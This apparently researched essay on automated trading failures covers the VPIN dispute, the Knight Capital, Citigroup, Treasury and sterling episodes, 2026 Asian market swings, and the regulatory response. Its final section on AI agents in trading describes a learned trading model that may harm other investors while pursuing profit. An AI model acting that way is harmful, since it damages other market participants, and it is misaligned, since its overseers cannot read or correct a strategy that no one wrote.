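VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |B₅₀ − S₅₀|) ÷ (50 × 40,000)

B and S are the purchases and sales in each bucket. A bucket with 28,000 purchases and 12,000 sales contributes an imbalance of 0.4. The measure runs from 0, when purchases and sales match in every bucket, to 1, when each bucket contains only purchases or only sales.

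Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported in 2011 that VPIN had been unusually high for a week and reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, two minutes before the sell program began. They had calculated these readings after the crash, so nobody had relied on them in real time. They proposed a futures contract based on VPIN so the public could follow the readings. According to strategy+business, they also filed for a patent and urged regulators to use VPIN to watch the market.

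Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, repeated the calculation with a complete record of E-mini trades starting in January 2008. VPIN rose during the day from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been above 0.53 on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and it reached its record high only after the crash was over. Some of those 26 days fell during the financial crisis and may have deserved attention, but an alarm set at 0.53 would have gone off too often to justify stopping the market.

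Their other criticism concerns the one-minute bars. Suppose purchases and sales are equal within every minute, and the price is as likely to rise as to fall. If 4,000 contracts trade each minute, a bucket of 40,000 contains ten bars. Some bars count as purchases and others as sales, so they partly cancel out and the average imbalance is about 0.25. If 20,000 contracts trade each minute, the bucket contains only two bars and the average is 0.5. At 40,000 a minute, one bar fills the bucket and the imbalance is always 1. VPIN has risen fourfold because trading became faster, although the balance of orders did not change.

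Andersen and Bondarenko found that this effect explained nearly all the systematic variation in VPIN. When they replaced the one-minute bars with blocks containing a fixed number of contracts, VPIN's link with trading volume almost disappeared, and higher readings went with lower volatility instead of higher. This version of VPIN also rose before the crash but did not reach extreme values.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they had not drawn, and that independent research supported the measure. They had by then changed how they separated purchases from sales. But Andersen and Bondarenko had also tested VPIN calculated that way, and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. They added in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that VPIN did not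 improve forecasts of volatility once they took account of current volume and volatility, which anyone can observe directly.

The evidence favours the critics' view that VPIN gave no distinctive warning on 6 May. One-sided orders could still be harmful, and a better measure of them could still be useful. But even on the most favourable reading, VPIN would have given only a few hours' notice that day and no clear alarm on 5 May.

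### How long the reconstruction took

The two agencies' staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the full joint report on 1 October 2010 (SEC, 2010). They needed 148 days to explain 36 minutes of trading, largely because they had to gather and check enormous amounts of data from many sources. A journal received the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which began as part of that work, in December 2010 and accepted it in June 2016. Sarao's alleged part in the events became public in 2015, although the exchange had held the records of his orders all along.

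## Trading failures and sudden price moves, 2012 to 2026

Researchers still disagree about why buyers disappeared in the 2010 crash. Some later disruptions are easier to explain, because one firm made a mistake and its controls failed to stop it. Others look more like 2010, in that prices moved violently and investigators could not determine why. A firm can repair its controls after a mistake, but it is much less clear who could have stopped a price move with no single source.

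### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which commissioned the paper by Angel and colleagues, accounted for about 10% of trading in US listed shares. Knight used an order router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it updated the router to work with a new NYSE programme for small investors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the update went wrong.

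The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update was supposed to replace the old function, and it reused the same software switch. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

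In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

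The staff could also intervene, but they made things worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading, even though disconnecting it did not require understanding the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Switching the system off did not undo the completed trades, and Knight bore the loss on its unwanted positions. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices, and some gained while others lost. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

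Measuring the share of decisions delegated to automated systems would not have revealed this risk, because the router had been splitting and sending orders for years. An accident in October 2011 was a better clue. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems used test data to post real quotes. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

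### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the original mistake was human. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

Two British regulators reconstructed the morning's events in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The trader checked one field that normally showed the value of the basket, but a data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. The trader did not check other fields, which showed the true value.

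At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override, without reading the full list. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom, and it only reported that missing data had prevented the calculation. A second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

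| What stopped the orders | Value stopped |
|---|---|
| Limits in the order-entry system that a trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Checks on arrival in the trading system | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation at 9:10 | About $25 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket. The trader had also chosen an execution algorithm that spread the sale over the rest of the day, which left time to notice the error. The algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received, when the trader cancelled the order.

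The people responsible for monitoring did not stop any of it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk saw the market falling and searched the news for a cause, without realising that it might be their own firm. The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a colleague's work in a separate risk system, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. Another team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

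An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The drop lasted a few minutes. The cancellation covered only orders that had not yet traded, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. In Germany, BaFin fined a related company a further €13 million over its trading controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

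Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard limit on the total value of a basket in 2013, which would have stopped the entire order. London had no such limit until 11 days after the error, although the PRA had been criticising the firm's trading controls since 2018. London had also loosened a control that suspended sales of a stock after a set price move. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, during the pandemic, and did not review it again until after the error.

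On paper, a person approved this order twice, so counting approvals would have suggested strong human control. A more useful measure would be how often traders cancelled an order after seeing a warning. If they almost never cancelled, either the warnings were mostly false alarms or the traders had stopped reading them.

### US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

Prices in the market for US government debt moved suddenly in October 2014, and no comparable mistake explains the move. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with the staff of four other agencies, used confidential records of orders and trades to study it. The report measures the move by the yield on 10-year Treasury notes, which falls when their price rises.

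The yield was 2.02% at 9:33 a.m. New York time. It fell to 1.86% in just over six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later. Its range for the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and each followed a major policy announcement.

The records did not label orders as manual or automated, so the closest substitute is the share of trading done by principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer. Banks also used automated trading, so the automated share was probably higher. The figures for the two short periods cover 10-year notes and futures, and those for the whole day cover several maturities.

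| Period | Principal trading firms: bonds | Principal trading firms: futures | Banks: bonds | Banks: futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole day | Over 50% | Over 50% | About 30–40% | Under 20% |
| 9:33–9:39, prices rising | 73.5% | 68.4% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| 9:39–9:45, prices falling | 62.3% | 56.6% | 33.6% | 24.5% |

The share for the whole day was close to normal, so it would not have been useful as a warning. The trading firms' share jumped during the most volatile minutes, but by then there was little time to act on the information. Their trading was also concentrated. Ten of the 37 firms did 94% of the group's trading in bonds, and the concentration index among those ten was about 2,300. The concentration was similar on other days, and these figures cover only those firms' part of the market.

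The five agencies considered several causes:

- Weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30. On past form, they should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 points, but it fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. The later plunge began more than an hour after the release.
- Many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were closing those bets. This helps explain the morning's fall in yields, but no group changed its holdings much during the 12 minutes.
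- Two large purchases of futures, worth about $300 million and $210 million, came near the start. Trades of that size were common and did not usually move prices so far.
- Some trading firms' algorithms bought aggressively as prices rose and added to their existing positions. Other algorithms at these firms kept offering to sell.

Prices turned at about the time several large sell orders became visible. The orders had been in the book all along, but futures traders can see only the ten nearest price levels on each side. The timing suggests the orders may have caused the turn, but most of them never traded, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury does not identify them as the cause.

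Traders could see the amount on offer in the order books fall sharply in the hour before the move. Between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about 20% of its average for that time of day. Principal trading firms kept the gap between buying and selling prices narrow but offered to trade much smaller amounts. Banks quoted worse prices and at times had almost no offers to sell bonds. Some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded manually or by voice.

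That was a form of human control, but each firm controlled only its own exposure, and withdrawing left the market thinner. The electronic platforms for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers, and trading continued throughout. On the platforms studied, nobody cancelled or adjusted any trades. Prices reversed most of the move without intervention, but that did not compensate buyers who had paid the highest price.

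The evidence is consistent with a thin market in which some programs amplified a price rise they may not have started. The agencies took nine months to publish their findings, which they called preliminary.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound's fall against the dollar two years later was much faster. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), a summary of Bank of England research, put it at nearly 10% within about 40 seconds. Most of the fall had reversed ten minutes later.

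Even the pound's lowest price is uncertain, because banks and investors trade currencies on many platforms and directly with each other. The pound was worth about $1.26 before the crash. The Independent reported a low of $1.15, a fall of about 9%. A Risk.net article, *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*, reported trades as low as $1.13 and said a group of banks had tried to set the official low at $1.18, which would make the fall only 6%.

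This disagreement affected customers with stop-loss orders, because the official low could determine whether the market had reached their price. In 2010, the exchanges cancelled trades under a single rule, but here the dealers had to negotiate what the price had been.

It was just after midnight in London and early morning in Asia. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found no single cause in its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). It emphasised the time of day, stop-loss orders and heavy selling by traders hedging options. To stay hedged, sellers of some options must sell more pounds as the pound falls, much as portfolio insurance required investors to sell shares in 1987. According to The Independent, investigators could not rule out a typing error but had no hard evidence of one.

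Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, noted in the speech *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders had withdrawn. This makes it hard to blame either group alone, but it does not show which left first or how much each had been trading.

*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) uses reports to the FCA to study the crash in a related market, currency derivatives. These were mostly forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies later at a fixed price. The paper counts the crash as lasting 21 minutes, during which dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of its usual level and the cost of buying and then reselling rose about sixtyfold.

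Dealers normally pass on the risk from their clients' trades by trading with each other. Trades between dealers fell from 61% to 2% of transactions, and dealers could offset only 31% of their client trades. Schroeder and colleagues think this may explain why dealers stopped offering reasonable prices to clients. Other financial firms took part in 98% of the remaining volume, up from 35%, and bought pounds at low prices. This group includes hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders, so its share of volume is not even a rough measure of how much trading was automated.

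People who were awake could see the pound falling on their screens. *Anatomy of flash events*, a set of slides on the New York Fed's website, puts the initial fall at 15 seconds and calls this a long time, in which traders could see what was happening, react and trade. That is enough time for thousands of automated trades, or for a person to withdraw a quote. But it is too short for a person to find out whether there has been important news, which they would need to know before deciding to buy. There was also no central exchange that could pause the whole market.

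The pound recovered to about $1.24, and the BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reported that traders had suffered no significant losses. That describes traders as a whole, but a customer whose stop-loss order sold pounds near the bottom could still have lost money. In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), the BIS was more concerned about the effect on confidence than the immediate damage, because such events were spreading to more markets.

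### Chinese and Korean technology shares in 2026

The swings in Asian technology shares in June and July 2026 lasted weeks. On 23 June, South Korea's main share index fell 9.99% and trading stopped for 20 minutes. By 21 July the index was 26% below its peak for the year. In China, the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, rose 8.4% on 9 July. On 13 July, 187 Chinese stocks fell by the maximum the exchanges allow in one day, and on 21 July the STAR 50 rose 10.7%.

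These figures come from 虎嗅网's *跌停潮之后* (2026), or "After the Wave of Limit-Downs", an *Economic Observer* essay republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu. The essay examines the charge that quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose and time their trades, made China's swings worse. It attributes Korea's swings instead to leveraged products, trend-following small investors, and the very large weight of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in the index.

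Critics of the Chinese funds cite estimates that they hold only 2–3% of the value of tradable shares but account for 30–40% of daily trading. If so, the funds trade their holdings roughly 14 to 33 times as often as other investors do. Many of their models also buy rising shares and sell falling ones, which could deepen a fall, much as portfolio insurance probably did in 1987.

High turnover does not prove this, because a fund that buys and sells equal amounts has no net effect on the balance of orders. The argument about the funds' risk limits is more convincing. When losses reach a set threshold, separate software forces a fund to sell, even if the shares are cheap according to its trading model. The limit protects each fund's investors, but if many funds have similar limits, they all sell at once, and the buyers that normally steady the market become sellers.

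The funds reply that panic does not drive their trading and that their models often buy after a sharp fall. Their defenders add that too many investors had made the same bet on technology shares. The STAR 50 had gained 64% in the first half of the year. On 2 July, Meta announced plans to rent out spare computing capacity, which investors took as a sign that demand for AI hardware might be peaking. Technology shares also fell in the United States and Korea, so Chinese funds can hardly explain the whole decline.

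The essay also argues that human-run institutions sold at least as actively. From 13 to 17 July, accounts reserved for institutions appeared more than 900 times on the published lists of the most active traders, more than several brokers associated with quantitative funds combined. This is weak evidence, because it counts appearances instead of money, and an institutional account can also follow a model.

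On balance, crowding is the better explanation for why prices fell, and similar risk limits may explain part of why they fell so fast. Nobody outside the exchanges can check this, because the published data showed prices, turnover and the lists of active accounts, but not which sales a risk limit had forced. Investors had days to change their positions, and Korea's trading halt gave them a short pause. Later rallies restored some of the value of their shares, but did not make up the losses of anyone who had already sold.

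China's exchanges probably have much of the evidence needed to test the critics' claims. Since July 2025, their rules have required program traders to report to them and have classified an account as high-frequency if its orders and cancellations total at least 300 in a second or 20,000 in a day. The exchanges could match these reports to trading records and publish net purchases by quantitative funds, other institutions and individuals for each minute of the worst days. Heavy net selling by quantitative funds in the minutes when prices fell fastest would support the critics, while net buying would support the funds.

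Timing alone would not show how far prices would have fallen without the funds. Researchers could estimate this by comparing companies in the same business whose shares had risen by similar amounts but in which quantitative funds held larger or smaller stakes. If the funds amplified the fall, the shares they owned most heavily should have dropped further and then rebounded more. The comparison would have to allow for the funds' preference for shares that are easy to trade. Regulators could also ask each fund for its logs, which should show whether the trading model or the risk limit triggered each sale.

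## What regulators required of automated trading

When Knight's router failed in 2012, an SEC rule already required brokers to block erroneous orders before they reached an exchange. Regulators and exchanges had been writing rules for computerised markets since the 1987 crash. Some of these rules slow or stop trading, some require firms to control their own programs, and others require records of what happened.

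### Pausing the whole market

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 and revised them in 2012. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains how the current version works:

1. Before the market opens, a shared data system calculates three trigger levels, which are 7%, 13% and 20% below the S&P 500's previous close.
2. From 9:30 a.m., it compares the index with these levels every second.
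3. If the index falls to the 7% or 13% level before 3:25 p.m., the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading all shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each of these levels can stop the market only once a day.
4. The exchanges hold auctions to set new prices, and trading resumes.
5. If the index falls 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

Software decides when to stop the market, using a rule that people wrote in advance. In March 2020, the slowest part of the process was at CME Group, where staff heard of each halt on a conference call and then halted share index futures by hand, which took about a minute.

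The 7% trigger stopped the market four times that month, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of trigger | S&P 500's change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. Quoted prices steadied soon after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. But the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, so the industry was reviewing its own rules.

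The findings of academic studies vary more. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, found that trading costs fell and selling pressure eased after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, though investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Both findings could be right if the disturbance after reopening was brief. It is hard to know what would have happened without the halts because they covered every US share at once.

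Critics also worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. The trade association's study found that traders held back just before the halts, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. In an MIT Sloan article, the economist Chen asked whether so many pauses were necessary during a major economic shock. Chen's model suggests that the mere presence of a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices.

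March 2020 was also a poor test of whether circuit breakers can stop a fall that trading programs are making worse, since investors had an obvious reason to sell. In May 2010, when programs probably did deepen the fall, the market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger. The only pause that may have helped was CME Group's five-second halt in one futures contract.

### Price bands and the halts of 24 August 2015

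Within weeks of the 2010 crash, exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares after large price moves. Starting in April 2013, they replaced these pauses with limit up-limit down (LULD), which the LULD Plan Participants (the exchanges and FINRA) describe as combining price bands with trading pauses.

The system averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around the average. With an average of $40 and a band of 5%, the share can trade only between $38 and $42. If trading gets stuck at the edge of the band, the share's main exchange pauses it for five minutes and then holds an auction. Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not have fallen from about $40 to one cent within three minutes. But the band moves with the average, so a share can still fall just as far over a longer period.

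On the morning of 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses. According to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that own many securities but trade like a single share. These pauses affected only 327 products, an average of more than three each, so many must have reopened and soon hit a band again. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

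Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. That morning, nearly half of the shares the funds held did not start trading when the NYSE opened, because of the exchange's safeguards against a crash. Without current prices for those shares, buying a fund was risky even if it looked cheap. Delayed openings had caused a similar problem in 1987. But the delays that morning cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

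In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that trading volume jumped while other traders reduced their offers to buy and sell. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to have trading pauses, which suggests that investors used them to sell the whole market quickly.

ICI, which represents fund companies, argued that the bands had worked and that other trading rules were at fault. In *Strengthening U.S. equity*, the NYSE also accepted that markets needed strengthening for such events. The bands did stop trades at prices far from recent ones, as intended. But repeated pauses suggest that five minutes was often too short to bring back buyers, and one safeguard had helped to set off another.

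### Checks by brokers and trading firms

Some brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without checking them first. The SEC ended this with the market access rule, adopted in 2010. The broker must set credit or capital limits, and its software must check every order against those limits before sending it on. The software must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

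Knight broke this rule in 2012 because it had not connected its account limit to its order router. The SEC found this out only after Knight's loss. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's reasons to be careful. The rule's successes are harder to count, because orders that brokers block never appear in market data. Regulators could ask brokers to report how many orders they block and how many of those were errors.

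MiFID II, which has applied in the EU since January 2018, covers more stages of a trading program's development and use. A firm must test the program away from the live market, and a designated person must approve its use. While the program trades, staff must monitor it, and the firm's systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. It must review its systems and controls every year.

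These duties cover most of what went wrong at Knight, from the untested old code to the lack of a shutdown procedure. Yet similar duties, under EU rules that Britain kept when it left, did not prevent Citigroup's error in 2022. The staff who received Citigroup's alerts did not act on them. Some people now propose a shut-off function for AI agents as well, but such a function is useful only if someone realises in time that they need it.

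### Regulation Automated Trading, 2015 to 2020

US futures markets had no equivalent of MiFID II's duties for trading firms. The CFTC tried to introduce some in November 2015, when its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Massad (2015), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*, said that more than 70% of futures trading was automated. About 35% of trading came from firms that connected directly to the exchanges and had not registered with the CFTC.

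The proposal would have required such firms to register if they traded their own money using algorithms. Trading firms, the brokers that handled their orders and the exchanges would each have had to check orders before they were executed. Firms would also have had to test and monitor their programs. Massad said that these measures largely reflected what the best firms already did, and that a faulty algorithm could cause serious trouble even at a small firm.

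The hardest dispute was over source code, the instructions that make up a program. Firms would have had to keep their code and let the CFTC inspect it on request, as it could inspect ordinary business records. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and they wanted the CFTC to first obtain a subpoena, which a firm can contest in court. Brian Quintenz, a later commissioner, called access without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional".

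The case for access to the code is that trading records show what a program did but not always why. Researchers still cannot settle parts of the argument over the 2010 crash without seeing the programs involved. But reading the code is not always enough. An inspector who read Knight's new code would not have learned that it was missing from one server.

The CFTC (2016) revised the proposal after receiving dozens of critical letters and holding a public meeting:

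| Issue | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks orders | The trading firm, its broker and the exchange | The trading firm or its broker, and the exchange |
| Which orders | Algorithmic orders | All electronic orders, including those people enter |
| Which firms | Potentially thousands, by some critics' estimates | About 120, selected by trading volume |
| Access to source code | On request | By subpoena, or by a special request that the commissioners approve |
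| Firms' reports on their controls | A detailed annual report | A shorter annual certification |

The revision met many of the objections, but selecting firms by volume left out the small firms that Massad had worried about. Checking all electronic orders was an improvement, because a person can also enter a disastrous order, as the trader at Citigroup later did. Commenters sent another 27 letters, and many still argued that the rules were too detailed and cost more than they were worth.

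The CFTC never adopted the rule. In 2020 its commissioners, by then a different group, voted three to two to withdraw it. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) contains statements from both sides. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal was based on the false assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought it would have locked in a list of controls from 2015, although trading volumes had since grown by over 50%. Quintenz believed that exchanges and firms already had good reasons to control their own risks.

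Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, cited a recent surge in message traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on short-term interest rates. Traffic reportedly increased tenfold in the autumn of 2019, and the exchange raised its penalties and began disconnecting repeat offenders only afterward. Behnam argued that limits on messages could have prevented the surge, and that objections to a few provisions did not justify discarding the rest. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, agreed that some provisions may have gone too far but wanted to build on the others.

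Tarbert's complaint about frozen controls is weaker than it sounds, because the proposal listed types of control and let firms choose the limits. Self-interest is also an unreliable safeguard. The risk of ruinous losses did not make Knight careful enough, and firms have even less reason to prevent losses that fall on others. But Behnam's best recent example from futures was a flood of messages rather than a crash, so the rule's benefits were uncertain. The compromise on source code had removed the strongest objection, and the CFTC could have dropped the source code provision and still kept registration and testing.

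The CFTC instead adopted three principles in December 2020. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must also check all electronic orders before execution and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are "reasonably designed" for these purposes.

Behnam complained that the principles were three sentences long and required nothing new. Quintenz supported them but also thought they only put existing practice into law. The principles let exchanges update their controls as technology changes, but they place no direct duty on trading firms. Without registration, the CFTC also lost a chance to keep a list of the main automated traders and follow them across exchanges.

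### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC had more success in making trading visible, though it took much longer than planned. Before 2012, US regulators had several sets of records in different formats, and combining them was slow and error-prone. The SEC proposed a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), 20 days after the 2010 crash.

Suppose a customer asks a broker to sell 10,000 shares, and the broker's software splits the order among three exchanges. The broker reports when it received the order and where it sent each piece. The exchanges report each piece's arrival and any change, cancellation or trade. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links these reports into one history, so a regulator can follow the order across all three exchanges without asking each for its records.

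The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) grew. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges announced in July 2024 that the system was complete. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million after cuts.

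FINRA (2026) calls an audit trail of this kind essential and blames much of its cost on design choices in the SEC's rule. The SEC describes CAT as its only source of order records that covers all markets. Without it, staff took 148 days to reconstruct the 2010 crash. The time they now need to reconstruct a similar event would be a good test of CAT's value.

Brokers and exchanges have fought over the cost of the audit trail. A federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025 after Citadel Securities and a trade group sued, but put its ruling on hold so the SEC could respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC relaxed some requirements that September. In January 2026 it permanently ended the collection of investors' names, addresses and birth years, and in March it approved more cost savings in its *Joint Industry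 Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run CAT itself, with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports expected savings of more than $100 million a year. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same trading data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing system remains in place meanwhile. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and several other organisations as supporters of congressional funding. This funding would relieve the industry of the cost but make CAT depend on annual decisions by politicians.

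The proposal would require most firms' clocks to be accurate to within 50 milliseconds. This is enough to reconstruct a crash minute by minute, but not to tell which of two firms reacted first when they acted microseconds apart. Clocks that firms use only for manually handled orders could be off by a second. If regulators can separate manual from electronic events in CAT, they could count the orders people still handle by hand. Like CME's tag, this count would not show who chose the trade.

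Germany took a more direct approach in 2013, when a new law required traders to label orders generated by algorithms and identify the algorithm. An exchange can use the labels to follow one program's behaviour over many days. The EU later applied a similar idea in the decision-maker fields of reports on completed trades.

### How long the rules took

The table shows the time between each crash and the measures that followed.

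| Crash | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Market-wide circuit breakers, 1988 | About a year |
| May 2010 | Pauses for single shares, June 2010 | About a month |
| May 2010 | CME Group's manual-or-automated tag, June 2011 | 13 months |
| May 2010 | Price bands for single shares, April 2013 | Almost 3 years |
| May 2010 | Principles for futures exchanges, December 2020 | Over 10 years |
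| May 2010 | Complete Consolidated Audit Trail, July 2024 | Over 14 years |

Exchanges acted fastest, since they could change their own software and rules. Measures that required many firms to agree on costs, data or new duties took longest. Some of that delay was useful, because commenters on Regulation AT found real flaws in the proposal. But the 2010 crash was highly visible and affected almost every investor in US shares. A gradual loss of human control would give regulators no such obvious occasion to start writing rules.

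### No limit on the automated share

None of these rules limited the share of trading that software could do. The closest was probably an NYSE rule, in force from 1990 to 2007, that restricted index arbitrage on days when the market had moved sharply. Because it applied to one strategy and only on those days, it could not have held the overall share at any chosen level. Penalties for excessive messages discourage some automated orders, but a firm can avoid the penalties by writing more efficient software.

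Regulation NMS, by contrast, encouraged automation by protecting only quotes that could be executed automatically. In 2026 the SEC proposed repealing this protection, known as the trade-through rule, which its chairman called "a grave misstep" (Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). Repeal would give brokers more freedom to choose where they trade, but it would probably not bring back the specialists.

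Regulators mostly asked whether automated trading was orderly, fair and cheap, and seldom asked whether people should keep making particular decisions. Massad acknowledged in 2015 that some people doubted such fast trading served the markets well, but he did not address that question in the proposal.

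## AI agents in trading

People wrote the formulas behind portfolio insurance in 1987 and the sell program of 2010, and other people could read them. Some trading programs instead learn a strategy from data. Firms can now give an AI agent a goal in ordinary language and let it plan the steps. In both cases people decide less of what the software does, but the usual measure of automation does not change.

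### From written rules to learned strategies

A neural network turns inputs such as prices and news into an order through a long series of calculations, using numbers set by training. People choose the data, the goal and the limits on losses, but nobody writes the rule that connects a price to a trade. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall explored what this could do to markets. Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the whole financial system.

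One danger is that the model makes a mistake. Researchers found in 2014 that a change to an image too small for people to notice could make a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Hall asks whether a tiny price change could likewise turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell". Staff would struggle to tell whether the program had made an error or found real information in the prices. The sell program of 2010 was easier to diagnose because everything it did followed from a single rule.

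A model can also harm others by achieving its goal. If many investors are about to sell, a program trained to maximise profit may learn to sell first, even when the asset is already cheap, as some human traders did in 1987. An inspector could search hand-written code for such an instruction, but can't do the same with a learned model because no line of code specifies the strategy.

Hall expects competition to spread these models, because investors move money to whatever performs best. As a young trader, he prepared several trades before US employment figures came out, then rushed to enter the right one by hand. That is no longer a sensible way to try to make money. He suspects that firms would eventually settle on similar models and amplify shocks by trading alike, but he calls this an intuition and accepts that a market of learned models could be as diverse as a human one.

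*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that delegating to an AI agent differs in kind from more sophisticated algorithmic trading. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents' decision rules even in principle. Brunnermeier calls this "asymmetric understanding" and proposes separate market segments to preserve a human fallback.

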